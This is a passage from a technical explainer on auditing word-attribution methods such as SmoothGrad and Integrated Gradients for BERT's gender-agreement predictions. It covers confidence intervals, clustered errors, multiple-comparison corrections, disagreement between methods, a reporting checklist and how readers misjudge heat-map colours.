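The swap may reduce a large lead without reversing it, so an unchanged answer does not prove that BERT did not use the cue. Suppose the lead fell by more than 2 logits in 18 of the 60 sentences and by less than 0.5 in the other 42. SmoothGrad ranks the cue first in 14 of the 18 and in 34 of the 42, and those 34 are the clearest errors. To rule out redundancy, one can mask "ballet" and repeat the swap. If the lead now changes a lot, BERT can use "girl" when "ballet" is missing.

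BERT can be right 90% of the time in this example, even though its answer depends on the cue much less often, because the other words usually fit the gender of the cue. If the set had contained both versions of every sentence, at most 20 of the 180 correct answers could have been paired with one of BERT's 20 errors, so swapping the cue would have changed at least 160 of them. Including both versions therefore makes accuracy a test of whether BERT uses the cue.

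### How certain the numbers are

A pass rate p measured on n independent sentences has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of the pass rate is 3.5 percentage points if 50% of 200 sentences pass, and 2.8 points if 83% of 180 sentences pass. In the second case, the 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 78% to 89%.

The standard error of the difference between the two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. SmoothGrad's rates of 85% and 80% have standard errors of 3.3 and 5.2 points, so the difference of 5 points has a standard error of 6.1 points and an interval from −7 to 17 points. The audit therefore rules out a gap near the 65 points for masking each word, but it does not show that the two rates are equal. An audit of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 17 points. Having the same chance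 of detecting a 5-point gap would require about 2,100 correctly predicted sentences.

These formulas assume that sentences are independent, but sentences from the same template are not. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for similarity between results within each group. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. In the extreme case, where 200 sentences come from 20 templates and all ten sentences from a template pass or fail together, there are effectively only 20 observations. The standard error at a 50% pass rate is then 11 percentage points instead of 3.5.

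Miller also recommends comparing two systems item by item when both have processed the same items. Suppose that, in the 120 sentences where the swap matters, masking each word finds the cue in 13 that SmoothGrad misses, and SmoothGrad finds it in 7 that masking misses. The difference is 6 sentences, or 5 percentage points. The standard error is 3.7 points if we calculate it from the differences on each sentence and 4.3 if we treat the two rates as independent. Either way, the difference is too small to show which method is better on these sentences.

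SmoothGrad's random noise adds another source of uncertainty. Suppose five runs with different random seeds rank the cue first in 147, 149, 150, 151 and 153 of the 180 sentences. This narrow range shows only that the noise hardly affects the total. Treating the five runs as 900 independent results would give a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, which is too small because the runs use the same 180 sentences. Averaging the five results for each sentence before calculating the standard error avoids this mistake. The top word in individual sentences can also change between runs while the total stays steady, so these changes are worth counting too.

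Using more noisy copies reduces this variation. *SAM* (2020) compared SmoothGrad maps made with 50 copies, the original default, with maps made with 100 to 800. The maps were consistently less similar for ordinary image classifiers than for classifiers trained to be robust, even though the ordinary classifiers' maps could look stable. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* found that lower noise needs fewer copies, so the number needs rechecking whenever the noise level changes.

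Researchers disagree about how to calculate intervals for small samples. Miller uses the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results are approximately normal. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that this is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred items, and that bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also perform poorly. If SmoothGrad had found the cue in all 60 sentences of the smaller group, the formula above would give a standard error of zero, while the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, would run from 94% to 100%. For 48 out of 60, the two methods give similar intervals, 68% to 88% for Wilson and 70% to 90% for the simple formula.

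Testing many settings produces false discoveries. Four methods, three noise levels and two pronouns give 24 comparisons. If all were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 71%. Holm's correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/24, the next below 0.05/23, and so on. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies this or a less strict correction to every comparison, including those a user might prefer to leave out.

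Finally, the result concerns one trained copy of BERT. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) examined copies pretrained from different random starting points. It measured how strongly gender bias affected the results of systems built on these copies to link pronouns to nouns. The average score per copy varied by 0.11 around a mean of 0.45, about twice the 0.05 expected if differences in pretraining had no effect. An audit on gender agreement should therefore include several copies if it is to support conclusions about BERT in general.

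### Reading a combination of results

The tests are most informative in combination. This table lists common patterns, with "effect" meaning the measured change in the contrastive score:

| Pattern | Likely meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Cue ranks high whether or not swapping it has an effect | The method marks the expected word regardless of use | Don't use the map to infer reliance on the cue |
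| Cue ranks high mainly where swapping it has an effect | The scores track use in this type of sentence | Test other types of sentence |
| Cue ranks low although swapping it has a large effect | Saturation, too much noise or an unsuitable reduction | Try Integrated Gradients, less noise or the signed dot product |
| Cue ranks low and swapping it has no effect | The attribution may be correct | Swap or mask the top-ranked word |
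| Passes randomisation, fails erasure | Scores depend on the weights but miss the words that matter, or several cues are redundant | Mask words in pairs and see what BERT predicts in the new blanks |
| Passes erasure, fails randomisation | Scores may follow word type, position or embedding length, which happens to pick out important words | Compare with simple rules such as the nearest noun |
| Gradient methods disagree with each other | They use different settings or answer different questions | Match the settings, then compare each with measured effects |
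| Methods agree with each other but not with measured effects | They share a weakness, such as saturation | Trust the measurement for that change to the input |
| Top word changes with the random seed | Too few noisy copies, or two words are nearly tied | Add copies and report ties |

Results should also be reported separately for correct and incorrect predictions. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* reports that always picking the nearest noun passed 14% of the Syneval items when the model chose the right verb and 86% when it chose the wrong one. A single average would hide how much a preference for nearby words could help a method pass.

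### When methods disagree

Disagreement is common, particularly in transformers. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared attributions for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and for a recurrent network, a BiLSTM. Both were classifiers, and SmoothGrad was not among the methods. The table gives the range of average Kendall's τ over five datasets:

| Methods compared | DistilBERT | BiLSTM |
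|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLift | 0.05–0.22 | 0.25–0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients and LIME | 0.11–0.29 | 0.21–0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.39–0.55 | 0.65–0.97 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04–0.18 | 0.22–0.81 |

Without ties, a τ of 0.1 means two methods put 55% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate the same quantity, yet they barely agreed on DistilBERT. Grad-SHAP agreed better with Integrated Gradients because it builds on that method.

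As Jain and Wallace cautioned, unimportant words can lower τ. In one film review, nearly all methods highlighted "technically", but the average τ was only 0.01. An audit should therefore also report how often two methods share the same top word.

Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement with another method is no evidence of faithfulness, because nobody has shown that the other method is right. They suggest trying several methods and having people check which explanations match human intuition. But that tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. In the invented audit, people would have approved of SmoothGrad's maps in the sentences where "girl" had almost no effect.

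Sarpong and Commey propose a more useful procedure for when two methods disagree. One first checks that both methods explain the same output score and assign scores to the same units, such as whole words. One then compares their baselines and what each treats as a missing word, and repeats each calculation with more samples or steps to measure its numerical error. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks is a real difference between the methods. One can then use the measured effects of swaps or masks to determine which method answers the question at hand.

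Differing most from the other methods is some reason to distrust a method, but not enough to reject it. In classifiers trained on random labels, Kamp and colleagues found that the outlier had the strongest position bias in all six combinations of model and dataset, and the strongest preference for certain words or punctuation marks in four of the six. But if most methods spread their top scores fairly evenly, the least even one will naturally differ most from the rest. The outlier could also be the only method to detect something real.

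Their study also shows that erasure tests can fail to identify a biased method. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for every method they reported, including the heavily biased plain gradient, because the classifiers had not learned to rely on any token. Counting which positions and words rank first across many sentences reveals such biases and takes very little compute.

### What to report

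Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item checklist for attribution studies in July 2026. They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Here it is applied to the invented audit:

| Item | What the report would state |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Unmodified BERT-base; logit of the correct pronoun minus the other |
| Units and display | Whole words; signed dot product; special tokens excluded |
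| Baseline | None for SmoothGrad; [MASK] for masking each word |
| Noise or meaning of absence | Normal noise on token embeddings, 30% of the typical embedding length in total |
| Path or sampling | 50 noisy copies per sentence |
| Mathematical guarantees | Scores need not add up to the contrastive score |
| Randomness and error | Five seeds; cue first in 147 to 153 sentences |
| Randomisation | Cue first in at most 14% of sentences in 20 scrambled models |
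| Faithfulness and stability | Erasure and swap results; share of sentences whose top word changes with the seed |
| Known failure modes | Saturation, redundant cues, embeddings unlike those in training |

A study could complete all ten items and still miss the main problem in this audit, because the ninth item requires only one measure of faithfulness and the average erasure result looked good. Sarpong and Commey themselves cite evidence that popular measures correlate weakly with each other, and that the best method on one is often the worst on another.

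For masked words, the report should give the number of sentences left after each selection step, here 200, 180 and 120, and the results for the excluded sentences. It should also give the number of templates the sentences come from, separate results for each pronoun, and results for the simple baselines. Masking each word in turn is an especially important baseline because it also takes less compute. For twelve context words, it takes 13 forward passes, including one for the original sentence, while SmoothGrad with 50 copies takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes.

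### How people read heat maps

Even a faithful attribution can mislead if readers misjudge the colours. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 short reviews each, with random colour intensities on the words. Participants rated how important one word per review had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7, which a perfect reader would have judged by colour alone.

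Colour had by far the strongest effect on ratings, but they also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, and words with strong positive or negative sentiment got higher ones. Some people openly relied on their own opinion, including one who gave a full stop a 3 "even though the AI coded it as red color". This bias matters especially for faithfulness, because readers may discount a highlighted word precisely when the model relies on something unexpected.

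Word length also affected ratings in a German study with a fact-checking task and in an English study with real Integrated Gradients scores. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length, probably because every word then gets the same drawing area. Most of the other effects remained.

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found that the colours of adjacent words also affect how important a word seems. They asked 100 people to rate the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences. With random colours, a word's rating moved towards the importance shown for the word on its left if the two formed a common phrase, and away from it if they did not. With real SHAP scores, the effects within phrases came from the word on the right instead, so it is not settled which neighbour influences the rating.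 In "ballet school", a strong colour on one word could change how important the other seems, even if the other word's score stays the same.

These were laypeople looking at classifiers, and researchers may read maps differently. Still, printing the scores as numbers or bars takes no extra work. Any example maps in a report should come from a random sample of the audited sentences, including some where swapping the cue had no effect.
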